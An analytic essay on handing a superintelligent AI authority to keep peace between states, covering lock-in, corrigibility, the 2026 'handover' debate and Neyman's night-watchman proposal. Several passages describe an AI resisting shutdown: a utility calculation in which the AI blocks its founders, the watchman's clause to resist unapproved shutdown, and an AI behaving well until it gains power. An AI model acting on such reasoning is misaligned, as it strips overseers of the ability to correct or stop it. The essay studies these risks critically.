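# Giving a superintelligent system authority over global coordination: lock-in and the difficulty of guaranteed shutdown

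## Delegated authority, lock-in and correction: the basic ideas

Some writers propose that states should one day give a superintelligent AI the job of keeping the peace among them. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and persuasion. The job would carry coordination authority, which is the power to make and enforce decisions that bind states, for example to prevent a war or limit the development of other AI systems. It is unclear whether states could take this power back if they later wanted to.

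Suppose the major powers build an AI to stop invasions and to prevent anyone from building a rival of comparable strength. They give it sensors, weapons and money, and write a procedure for ending its mandate into its charter. Twenty years pass without a major war. By then most of the founders have left office, and their successors want the power back, perhaps because the AI has interpreted its mandate more broadly than the founders meant, or because they no longer want to live under an AI's enforcement. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes a similar artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would prevent any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed on in advance.

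No AI system now holds authority of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of philosophical argument, mathematical models of idealised agents, the record of human institutions that received power and sometimes gave it back, and tests on AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Applying any of this evidence to a superintelligence requires some extrapolation. For example, the models' results depend on their assumptions, and no central bank or standing army has ever surpassed its founders' abilities in the way a superintelligence would.

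### Why states might delegate

The usual reason for giving a system this authority is an arms race. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race ahead with a dangerous weapon or AI programme. In the table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

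If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise and knows that the other side does too. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

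The problem does not depend on greed. Replacing the 4s with 2s removes any gain from racing against a rival that holds back. Mutual restraint can then sustain itself, but only if the states trust each other enough. A state that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to hold back still does better to race.

Suppose an enforcer reliably takes 2 points from any state that races. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2 instead of the 4 in the original table, which is worse than the 3 from holding back. Racing against a racing rival yields −1, which is worse than the 0 from holding back. Each state then does better by holding back whatever the other does, so it needs to trust the enforcer rather than its rival.

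They also need to be sure that neither of them can cancel the penalty. If A could switch the enforcer off on the day it decided to race, the table would go back to its first form, and B would foresee this and prepare to race too. States that delegate for this reason therefore have grounds to make the authority hard to withdraw, even if the AI works as intended. Much of the difficulty of taking the power back comes from this protection against cancellation, which the penalty needs in order to deter racing.

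The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, lists arms races among the problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest, while noting that they are speculating, that AI could succeed where treaties struggle. States with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. Neyman considers a race between the United States and China in which the side that is behind might start a nuclear war rather than let its enemy gain a decisive advantage.

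Political theory also offers some support. The principle of subsidiarity holds that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) accepts that this favours a higher-level AI role for problems that existing institutions demonstrably cannot handle. But Rost worries about where the transfer would stop, because if the AI is assumed to be better than any human institution at every task, the argument for giving it one task also applies to the next.

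### Singletons, handover and lock-in

An AI strong enough to police every state comes close to being a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The term covers a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship. A peacekeeping AI that left taxes and schools to governments would be a borderline case, but it would have the power to defend its position. Bostrom also describes a superintelligent singleton that the people living under it hardly notice, because it only enforces background conditions such as security.

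Bostrom worries that a bad singleton would lack the ordinary correctives. When one state among many ruins its economy, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and reformers at home can point to better examples abroad. Under a singleton, there are no other states to make these corrections possible. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce this danger. He also thinks a singleton with sufficiently advanced surveillance and security technology might be "perpetually stable".

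A handover is a deliberate transfer of lasting decision-making power from humans to AI, whereas in a seizure an AI takes that power without anyone's consent. A handover has founders who can set terms and build in safeguards before they give up control, so the design of those terms is worth studying. The word is now used in a public dispute about the intentions of AI companies, where some people mean something larger than peacekeeping by it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, with the final say over the future of the species. A peacekeeping mandate is at most a partial handover, as long as it stays within its limits.

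Lock-in is a state in which some value, rule or holder of power becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk similarly defined it as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a definition based on predictability, in which some feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain before a certain time, and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards.

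Their reason for departing from Ord bears directly on the peacekeeping case. Whether something is "impossible to change" depends on who could change it, which is unclear when the most powerful entity in the world is an AI designed by its makers to disfavour certain changes. Nothing outside such an AI would prevent it from stepping down at any moment, but an informed observer would confidently predict that it never will.

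### How correction can fail

The governments of year twenty may find that no rule permits what they want, perhaps because the founders deliberately left out an amendment procedure. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many groups would agree that some catastrophes must not happen even once, such as the use of weapons able to bring down civilisation. People who think this way have a motive to write a ban with no procedure for repealing it. Later governments could then act only outside the law, and they might not have the power to do so.

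In other cases the rule exists but nobody can carry it out. For example, the founding powers might hold the vote that the charter requires and declare the mandate over, while the AI continues as before on hardware that no human can find or reach. Such a system is practically uncorrectable, meaning that people have the legal right to change or stop it but not the ability. Rost explains why this failure is more likely with a superintelligence than with a central bank or a constitutional court. A legislature that delegates power to a central bank can still watch the bank, judge its performance and revoke the grant. With a superintelligence this relation may reverse, because the agent understands those who appointed it far better than they understand the agent. Rost therefore asks that engineers technically guarantee the legal power of correction, and that using it not require abilities greater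 than those of the body that uses it.

Correction can also fail even when the rule and the means are intact, because the people entitled to use them no longer want to. They may be content, or they may have disarmed and fear what would happen without the peacekeeper. They may have taken advice for twenty years from the system whose future they are supposed to judge. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions whose values can change only through certain people's decisions, so correcting such an institution's values depends on what those people come to want.

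A demanding procedure makes such a failure more likely. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers to amend or retire the night watchman. If there are five such powers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of favouring retirement, the chance that all five favour it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real governments would influence one another. But a single power that benefits from the arrangement could preserve it by refusing consent.

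Unwillingness is also the hardest of these failures to recognise. From outside, a population that has reflected and decided to keep its peacekeeper looks much like one that the peacekeeper has talked into keeping it, because in both cases nobody uses the procedure for removing it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their definition of lock-in, which does not distinguish a rash decision to fix the future from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

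### Why an AI might have a reason to stay in operation

Much of the theory about shutdown treats an AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the number for each outcome by that outcome's probability given the action, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a peacekeeping AI assigns a utility of 10 to a decade without a major war and 0 to a decade with one. It estimates the chance of peace at 90 per cent if it keeps running and 60 per cent if the founders shut it down. The expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it keeps running and 0.6 × 10 = 6 if it is shut down. If blocking the shutdown lowers expected utility by 1 point, blocking still yields 8, so the AI blocks the shutdown even though it assigns no value to its own survival.

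Instrumental convergence is the thesis that this pattern is general, and that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's 2012 version holds that certain instrumental values would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2026) quotes and criticises this version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

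Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once, and that staying in operation can serve one while damaging another. If the AI in the example gets a further 5 points for any outcome in which it respects the founders' instruction, accepting shutdown is worth 6 + 5 = 11 and blocking it is still worth 8, so the AI complies. The case for expecting resistance therefore rests on assumptions about which goals a system has and how much weight each carries. Anyone who relies on the AI complying has to show that developers can instil the goal of respecting the instruction and set its weight correctly.

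### Corrigibility, shutdownability and interruptibility

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI to accept correction, modification and shutdown, and to keep the means of correction working. The standard account comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who also built a mathematical model of a shutdown button. They set at least four requirements for a corrigible agent:

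1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any agent it creates must be corrigible as well.

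The last two would matter a great deal over twenty years. A peacekeeping AI would rebuild itself many times, and Neyman wants it to, so that the rest of the world can safely use stronger AI. A stop mechanism that worked in the first year would be useless if it had no connection to the fifth generation of the system. The ban on manipulation protects against one reason why the people with the power to correct the system might be unwilling to do so, but not against the others.

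Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist correction and then rely on barriers to stop it, since a machine smarter than its makers might find a way past barriers that looked solid to them. They want a design in which the incentive never arises. They note that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct without the systems' own cooperation.

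Shutdownability is a narrower property: a shutdownable system shuts down when told to and does not act to prevent the instruction. Thorstad compares the 2015 list with a later formulation by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A system could meet that standard and still deceive people about matters unrelated to the button, or refuse every change to its goals short of shutdown. The difference matters greatly for a peacekeeper, because governments that wanted only to narrow its mandate would have to choose between leaving all its authority in place and shutting it down. If they had disarmed in the meantime, shutting it down might frighten them more.

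A learning system is interruptible if being interrupted does not teach it to avoid interruption. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward for each delivery, while a supervisor halts it whenever it takes a corridor with people in it. An ordinary learner may learn that deliveries fail when the supervisor is near and start choosing routes out of the supervisor's sight. An interruptible learner learns about the routes as if the halts had never happened. This property gives little assurance about a system that has never been interrupted but works out in advance what it would lose if it were.

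In all three definitions someone gives the instruction, and in the 2015 list it is the programmers. For a coordination authority, rival states take the programmers' place. If any state can stop the system alone, the system cannot enforce anything against that state, and the arms race returns. If only one state can stop it, that state can use it as a weapon against the others. If all the states must agree to stop it, any one of them can block the shutdown.

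## The dispute over handing control to AI

The idea that an AI should keep the peace between states is part of a wider argument about whether humans should give AI lasting control over their affairs. That argument became much more public after the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Alexander defends some forms of handover against critics who tend to treat two beliefs as one.

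### Alexander's case for handover

Successionism is the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if human interests suffer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises Alexander's definition of handoverism as the belief that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. An aligned AI is one whose goals match those of the people it serves. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. Successionism has few defenders. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, discusses one, the writer Ginevra Davis, who proposes that creating a successor might fulfil humanity's purpose.

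Handoverists and successionists differ over whose interests the AI should serve, but both would put an AI in charge. A handoverist who mistakes a misaligned AI for an aligned one could bring about the outcome that a successionist is willing to accept. The distinction therefore protects people only if someone can reliably tell whether an AI is aligned.

Alexander also argues that a state is a service provider whose work AI may automate, as it automates other work. On this view, people value a government for results such as fair courts and safe streets, and would have little reason to insist on human officials if an AI produced better results. The argument is strongest for administration. Few people care whether a person or a program calculates their tax, as long as the amount is right and they can appeal it.

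Comparing an AI to a service provider may justify giving it the work of global coordination, but it gives no reason to surrender the power to take that work back. Customers can cancel a contract and find another supplier, which does much to keep suppliers honest. Citizens can similarly threaten to vote leaders out, and states can threaten to leave a treaty. But the customers of an AI with coordination authority would have deliberately made it hard to dismiss, for the sake of deterrence.

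Alexander describes five possible arrangements, which Parekh places on a scale that starts with today's human control. The arrangements' names refer to political and religious models, and the table shows who could still reverse each one, as inferred from those models. Claude, in the second name, is an AI model made by Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Model behind the name | Who could still reverse it |
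|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | A guardian that steps in when politicians threaten the constitution | Elected governments, on ordinary matters; on its own role, only the guardian |
| President Claude | A chief executive who holds office under a constitution | Voters, legislators or judges, if the AI leaves office when they tell it to |
| Parliament of Angels | An assembly of benevolent AIs | Humans, if they keep the power to dismiss members; otherwise a majority of the AIs |
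| Night Watchman | A minimal state that only keeps the peace | The founding powers, by the procedure they agreed in advance |
| God | A ruler without limits | Only the AI |

Turkey's army considered itself the guardian of the republic's secular constitution and several times forced elected governments out. An AI acting as a similar guardian would leave everyday politics to humans, who could repeal ordinary laws but could not remove the AI if it regarded its own position as part of what it guards. Turkish civilians eventually reduced the army's political power, partly by prosecuting officers, but it is hard to see what would take the place of prosecution with a superintelligence.

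President Claude looks easier to reverse because constitutions already have procedures for ending a president's term, but those procedures depend on police, soldiers and civil servants no longer obeying a president whose term is over. If copies of the same AI had taken over those jobs, President Claude would leave office only by choice. A Parliament of Angels reduces the danger from a single faulty AI, since the other members can outvote it. The protection is much weaker if developers trained all the members by similar methods, because the members might then share a fault and vote the same way.

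The Night Watchman stands fourth on the scale, next to God, although its duties are narrower than a president's. The order makes sense if the scale reflects how far the AI is beyond human control, rather than how many tasks it performs. ("The night-watchman proposal for an AI that keeps the peace" examines Neyman's version.)

In the last arrangement, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world "as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander seems to favour this arrangement. Only the AI could undo it, for example by deciding that people are better off governing themselves.

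### A delay until 2040

Alexander does not want AI companies to rush towards any of these arrangements. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a critical reply to another of Alexander's essays, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause in AI development, under the name Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the same name for its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040.

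A deal to pause development keeps the main decision open and leaves it to humans. Either government can leave the deal and resume development, though the first to leave could restart the race. Both can also extend the deal if the technical problems remain unsolved. Waiting preserves the option to build a superintelligence later, which matters because a state may be unable to dismantle one after building it.

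Under the plan, authority passes to AI at the end of the delay. Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of handover. If that transfer is permanent, the plan only postpones the irreversible step, and its benefit depends on what people learn during the delay.

The plan also challenges the argument that an AI peacekeeper is needed because states cannot coordinate. If two rivals can keep a ban on the most powerful technology for about fourteen years without a superintelligence to enforce it, they are better at coordinating than that argument assumes. A defender of delegation could reply that a temporary ban is easier to keep than a permanent one. As computing power gets cheaper, cheating would take fewer resources, and inspectors who could find every large data centre in 2030 might miss the smaller ones that would be enough to break the ban in 2045. Much of the disagreement about whether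 AI enforcement is necessary is about whether human enforcement could keep up.

### Consent, inevitability and conflict

Teslo's main objection is that handover leaves little room for self-government. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once an AI sets the direction of society, or when most of humanity would consent to the change. This objection applies even if the AI is perfectly benevolent, because people who are well looked after may still have lost the ability to choose how they live. It is weaker against a peacekeeper that leaves domestic politics alone. Even then, the great powers could place the citizens of a small country under an authority that they never accepted and cannot vote out.

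Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that such an AI is benevolent. Many of the people she met after moving to San Francisco seem to have accepted handing over control without an answer. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want to live under a benevolent AI, but saw no other possibility after superintelligence and preferred it to everybody dying.

Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is informal and does not come from a representative survey. According to Parekh, she had spent her first weeks in the city talking to people in and around the companies. Her figure also covers a range of attitudes, from people who welcome a benevolent superintelligence to people who are resigned to one. Williams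 repeats the figure as the share of the community that "supports" handover, which counts resigned people as supporters. Williams adds that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this resignation a "silent consensus". He gave a lecture on it at Harvard in October 2026 and adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which expresses his own views rather than OpenAI's. Ball said in the lecture that people in the AI industry share the consensus because they feel that machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments, not because they think this would be good. Ball opposes this outcome and rejects the feeling that it is inevitable.

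The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's argument that a believer in the consensus who had learned five or ten years ago what AI can do today would have expected far more unemployment and far more loss of human control than there has been. This is a fair point against people who expect humans to lose their place quickly as AI takes over their work. It has little bearing on coordination authority, which states could grant by treaty in a single day while employment remained high. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies that AI runs without humans begin to outcompete the others.

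In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) raises a more radical objection, arguing that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle. Zhou regards every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills that struggle for control. On this view, there is no single set of wishes for an AI to match, since even one person's wishes are inconsistent. Zhou concludes that nobody can trust any single force with authority over all these wills, and that a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject their loss of power.

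Zhou's last point applies to a peacekeeping AI. An AI that prevents all wars also protects the borders and distribution of power that existed when it started. A people without a state at that time might never get one, unless the AI also had a way to settle such claims. It would then be deciding political questions as well as preventing wars.

Alexander could answer that no government is perfectly aligned with its citizens, and that people accept imperfect governments because the alternative is worse. But they do so partly because they can replace those governments. A government with somewhat wrong values does limited damage before the next election, whereas a permanent ruler with the same values would do damage for as long as it ruled. The standard of alignment that an AI has to meet therefore rises as its authority becomes harder to reverse. Zhou's demand for perfect alignment is too strict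 for President Claude with a working constitution, but reasonable for a godlike AI that no one could remove.

### Whether opponents have an alternative

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover too, but criticizes its opponents for having no workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligent AI in the first place, Mowshowitz argues, every alternative proposed so far is either worse than handover or so unstable that it would collapse. Mowshowitz also writes that most AI companies know people do not want a handover and respond with vague talk of democratic processes, hoping that they and wiser AIs will work something out later.

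Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has offered one of the more specific alternatives. Barak wants humans to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it requires a cap on the rate of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Barak also thinks that on the present path humans would fail and quickly lose control. (OpenAI has made a proposal of its own to limit superintelligence, which "Stopping a system from outside" describes.)

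Competition is the main source of the instability. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" argues that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that the most successful organisations of recent decades have been those that commit themselves to AI. In his account, these organisations give more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original purpose. Because this happens without a formal agreement, nobody sets terms for the handover. Apollo Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to see this process more clearly through reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have already automated.

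Mowshowitz's charge is a fair criticism of people who reject handover but still want superintelligence soon. It is a much weaker argument against a long delay, which Mowshowitz allows as an exception and Alexander also supports. The lack of a good alternative does not make an AI more likely to be aligned, but it does make waiting riskier, because humans who keep control under unstable conditions may suffer a catastrophe before they have decided anything.

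### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

The news site Axios brought the dispute to a larger audience on November 25, 2026. Its sources said that executives at other AI companies were objecting to the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems. Critics saw this as a slippery slope towards giving up free will, though the executives had not named Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz considers the framing uncharitable because people already leave some decisions to AI when they use it to write software. He suspects that much of the criticism came from OpenAI.

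Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that this was his position. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, which Newsweek published the same month, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

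Williams does not believe the denial and thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Some of the evidence is suggestive. Parekh notes that the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Amodei once named the Culture, a civilisation run by benevolent AIs in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. Zhou mentions an Anthropic slide from 2023 that imagined a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz, however, found that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to an exception that Mowshowitz could find was a slide in a 2023 company presentation, which Amodei probably did not write.

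This evidence shows that the idea of handing control to AI circulates at Anthropic. It shows much less about Amodei's own intentions, since a person can admire a fictional society without planning to build it. A public denial is also weak evidence about private beliefs, particularly from the head of a company that had just sold shares to the public.

Amodei's distinction does not settle the case of an AI peacekeeper. To prevent war, the AI would have to decide which factories to inspect, what counts as preparation for an attack, and when to use force against a government. This would be a form of rule over the states under it, even though preventing war sounds like a task. It is also unclear which democratic process the AI would answer to, because there is no world electorate, and several of the states whose agreement it needs are not democracies.

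### If the judgement of alignment is wrong

Alexander's preferred arrangement begins only once people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. But they could be satisfied and still have missed a fault. In most fields, engineers and officials discover such mistakes when something goes wrong, and then correct them. After an irreversible handover, they could discover the mistake but not correct it.

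It is also unclear what the AI should be aligned with. The research organisation Forethought fears that AIs could lock in the moral beliefs of people in the twenty-first century, including the mistaken ones. It argues that if humans hand over control at all, they should choose AIs that reason carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these differ substantially from current practice. Such an AI would be harder to check, because when it did something its founders considered immoral, they would have to decide whether it understood ethics better than they did or had gone wrong, and they might be unable to tell.

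A simple calculation shows how irreversibility changes the decision. Suppose that permanent human control is worth 0, handover to an aligned AI is worth 100, and handover to a misaligned AI is worth −400. The founders think there is a 90 per cent chance that their AI is aligned. Handing over now is then worth

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50.

This is better than never handing over. But suppose that the founders can also wait ten years and continue testing. The delay reduces the value of a successful handover from 100 to 90. The tests never reject an aligned AI, and they expose a misaligned one 75 per cent of the time, in which case humans keep control and the result is 0. The chance that the AI is misaligned and passes anyway is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so waiting is worth

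0.9 × 90 + 0.025 × (−400) = 71.

Waiting scores 21 points higher than acting at once. If people could undo a bad handover, reducing the loss from 400 points to 40, acting at once would score higher by the same calculation.

| | Hand over now | Wait ten years, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| **A bad handover is permanent** | 50 | 71 |
| **People can undo a bad handover** | 86 | 80 |

Delaying a choice mostly wastes time if people can undo their mistakes and learn by trying, but they have to learn beforehand if the choice cannot be undone. Economists call the extra value of keeping such a choice open its option value.

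The result depends on how many misaligned AIs the tests catch. If ten years of testing exposed none, waiting would be worth only 41, which is less than handing over now. With these numbers, the tests have to catch at least 22.5 per cent of misaligned AIs for the delay to be worthwhile. They might catch fewer, because a capable AI that wanted power could behave well until it gained it, and tests on an AI without authority over states may reveal little about how it would use such authority.

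The case for waiting also depends on how dangerous the ten years are. If the chance that a war or another developer's misaligned AI causes a loss of 400 points before the founders decide exceeds about 4.5 per cent, waiting is no longer the better choice. Someone who thinks the world is close to a catastrophic arms race can therefore accept the calculation and still want to hand over control now. This is also why Mowshowitz's doubts about the alternatives matter so much.

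The founders' confidence also has a large effect. If the chance of alignment is really 75 per cent rather than 90, an immediate handover is worth −25, worse than never handing over, while waiting is still worth 42.5. People who have spent years building an AI and expect a rival to finish soon have strong motives to choose the higher figure.

The founders are making two judgements that the calculation combines into the single property of alignment: whether the AI has good values, and whether it will accept correction if it does not. If they are right that it will accept correction, they can recover from being wrong about its values, which moves them from the upper row of the table to the lower one. If they are wrong about correction, the constitutional limits on President Claude offer no more protection than the unlimited authority of God, because the AI would ignore them. Even with an AI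 that accepts correction, an arrangement is reversible only if someone still has the right to correct it, which nobody has under God.

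## The night-watchman proposal for an AI that keeps the peace

Neyman, an alignment researcher, wrote the forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* after a week's visit to Forethought, which has not endorsed the proposal. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, stops anyone from building a force that could prevent that protection, and does little else. Neyman proposes giving a superintelligence similar duties, with states in the place of citizens. The researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, but Neyman learned this only after writing the post.

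### The crisis it is designed for

Neyman imagines several countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build superintelligence as the conflict between them escalates. In this scenario, people expect AI to go from giving modest help with important decisions to far surpassing humans within a year or two, and researchers have more or less worked out how to train AIs that they trust to be aligned. The night watchman would be the central part of a treaty that ends the race.

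The night-watchman proposal depends most on the assumption that the AI is aligned. If AI develops more gradually and people do not fully trust it, Neyman suggests a conventional treaty instead, under which the powers build stronger AIs step by step and inspect each other's training. The night-watchman proposal is therefore not meant for governments that doubt whether their AI is aligned, but it would still tempt them if they feared a war more than they feared the AI.

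One commenter on the post argues that anyone able to build an aligned watchman might do better to build an AI that makes the world flourish. A defender of the watchman could reply that rival states can agree that they do not want a nuclear war even if they disagree about what a flourishing world would look like. Another commenter doubts that strong commitments require a superintelligence, since states can already threaten to use nuclear weapons against anyone who breaks an agreement. This commenter thinks states fail to commit because they do not know what they want to commit to. But few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor violation. A watchman that can disable a single weapons factory could make more believable threats.

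### What the watchman would do

The night watchman's main duty is to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophe, including invasions, genocide and the release of an engineered virus. Governments would still handle ordinary crime. Neyman imagines the watchman noticing Russian preparations to invade Poland. It would tell Russia that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The founding powers might have to supply the watchman's first forces.

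To keep the peace, the watchman has to observe the world. Neyman wants this surveillance to intrude as little as possible. Neyman expects invasions to be easy to detect and bioterrorism somewhat harder. An invasion needs an army, but a small group with a laboratory might be able to make a virus, so the watchman might need to look inside laboratories everywhere. One commenter points out that operators could wipe an AI inspector's memory of everything unrelated to weapons, which is impossible with a human inspector. Another replies that people would have little reason to believe that the searches were only for weapons, and that the power to search would tempt its holders to use it for other purposes.

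Rival superintelligences are the biggest threat to the watchman's ability to do its job. The watchman would either stop the training of AIs that might match it or audit them to make sure they would not interfere. It would also have to keep improving itself so that others could safely use stronger AI. Neyman tentatively suggests that it could earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. A watchman with its own income would be harder to restrain, because the founders could no longer weaken it by refusing to fund it.

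Neyman also wants the watchman to stop early claims to space. Suppose that in 1700 England had given the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy beyond the Earth. Neyman thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because its signers did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving up. A commenter replies that nobody would honour the treaty anyway, just as other countries almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal. That reply is weaker if a country can send machines to occupy its claim before anyone else gets there.

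The remaining duties are to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as dictatorships that use AI to make themselves permanent, and to prevent extortion in negotiations between states. These duties require much more judgement than spotting tanks at a border. The watchman would have to decide when a government's control over its own citizens had become permanent oppression, and when hard bargaining had become extortion. One commenter notes that most negotiating tactics are underhand in some sense, since they use leverage to change what the other side does.

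### The clauses on shutdown and amendment

The proposal has the watchman resist shutdown and changes to its aims unless they follow the agreed procedures. This keeps an aggressor from disabling it before an invasion. It also guards against takeover by hackers and secret retraining by a founding power that regrets its promise.

The clause on amendment and retirement is necessary because the founders will make mistakes and the world will change. It requires consensus to protect each power from the others. If three powers out of five could rewrite the watchman's aims, they could turn it against the other two, and a state that expected to be in the minority would refuse to sign.

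Together, the clauses require the watchman to distinguish lawful instructions from attacks. It must obey instructions given through the agreed procedure and resist every other attempt to change the watchman or switch it off. If the powers disagree about whether they have followed the procedure, the watchman acts on its own reading of the rules.

The procedure leaves much open to interpretation. Neyman does not want it to name the United States and China, because they may not be important in a hundred years, and compares naming them to a treaty that still gave significant power to the Vatican. But if the rules name no countries, someone has to decide which states count as major powers. Suppose there are five, four vote to retire the watchman, and the fifth breaks up in a civil war. One successor state votes for retirement, the other votes against, and each claims to be the rightful heir. The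 watchman must shut down if it recognises only the state that voted for retirement, but if it recognises the other, it must keep operating and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

A numerical rule would leave less room for judgement. The charter could define a major power as any state with at least 5 per cent of world output, for instance. Someone would still have to measure output and decide whether a close federation counts as one state or several. A watchman that earned its own income might also be able to influence the figures.

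The watchman would also have to judge whether consent was genuine. Its duty to prevent extortion would give it grounds to reject a vote that one power had obtained by threatening another. This would protect weak states from real threats, but it would also give a watchman that wanted to stay in power a plausible excuse to reject almost any vote, since negotiations over something so important would almost certainly involve pressure. Even an honest watchman could reject a valid vote by mistake.

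Neyman proposes that a group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistants should resolve ambiguities in the rules, as courts do in the United States. A human court would be outside the system, but it would work only if the watchman obeyed rulings against it. Neyman also suggests that the watchman could simulate a panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. The watchman would then interpret the rules itself, and it would be very hard for anyone to check that the simulated judges had decided as real ones would.

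The founders could tell the watchman to shut down whenever it is unsure whether a shutdown instruction is valid. An aggressor could then disable it by creating doubt, for example by forging a vote or sponsoring a rival government in one of the major powers. If the founders instead told it to keep operating when unsure, it might ignore a genuine vote. Requiring more certainty before the watchman accepts a shutdown instruction makes it more resistant to forgery, but also more likely to become practically impossible to correct, even if it never breaks its charter.

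### How often the powers would agree

Even if everyone interpreted the rules the same way, the powers would still have to reach a consensus. The earlier figure of 33 per cent assumed five powers that each independently had an 80 per cent chance of favouring retirement. If each has a 60 per cent chance, all five favour it only about 8 per cent of the time, although a majority does about two-thirds of the time.

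| Votes needed to retire the watchman | Each power favours it with probability 0.8 | Each power favours it with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **All five** | 33% | 8% |
| **At least four** | 74% | 34% |
| **At least three** | 94% | 68% |

Each power would have to be about 87 per cent likely to agree for an even chance of consensus. Adding more powers would lower the chance further. Ten powers, each 80 per cent likely to agree, would have about an 11 per cent chance of consensus.

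Real votes would not be independent. If the watchman destroyed a city by mistake, all the powers might turn against it together, and the chance of consensus could rise as high as 80 per cent, which is each power's own chance of agreeing. Rivalry would lower the chance of consensus. A state that expected to win wars after the watchman had gone would favour retirement, and its neighbours would oppose retirement for the same reason. Five powers could each favour retirement 80 per cent of the time and never all do so at once, if a different one objected each time. A government whose vote was the last one needed could also demand a lot in return.

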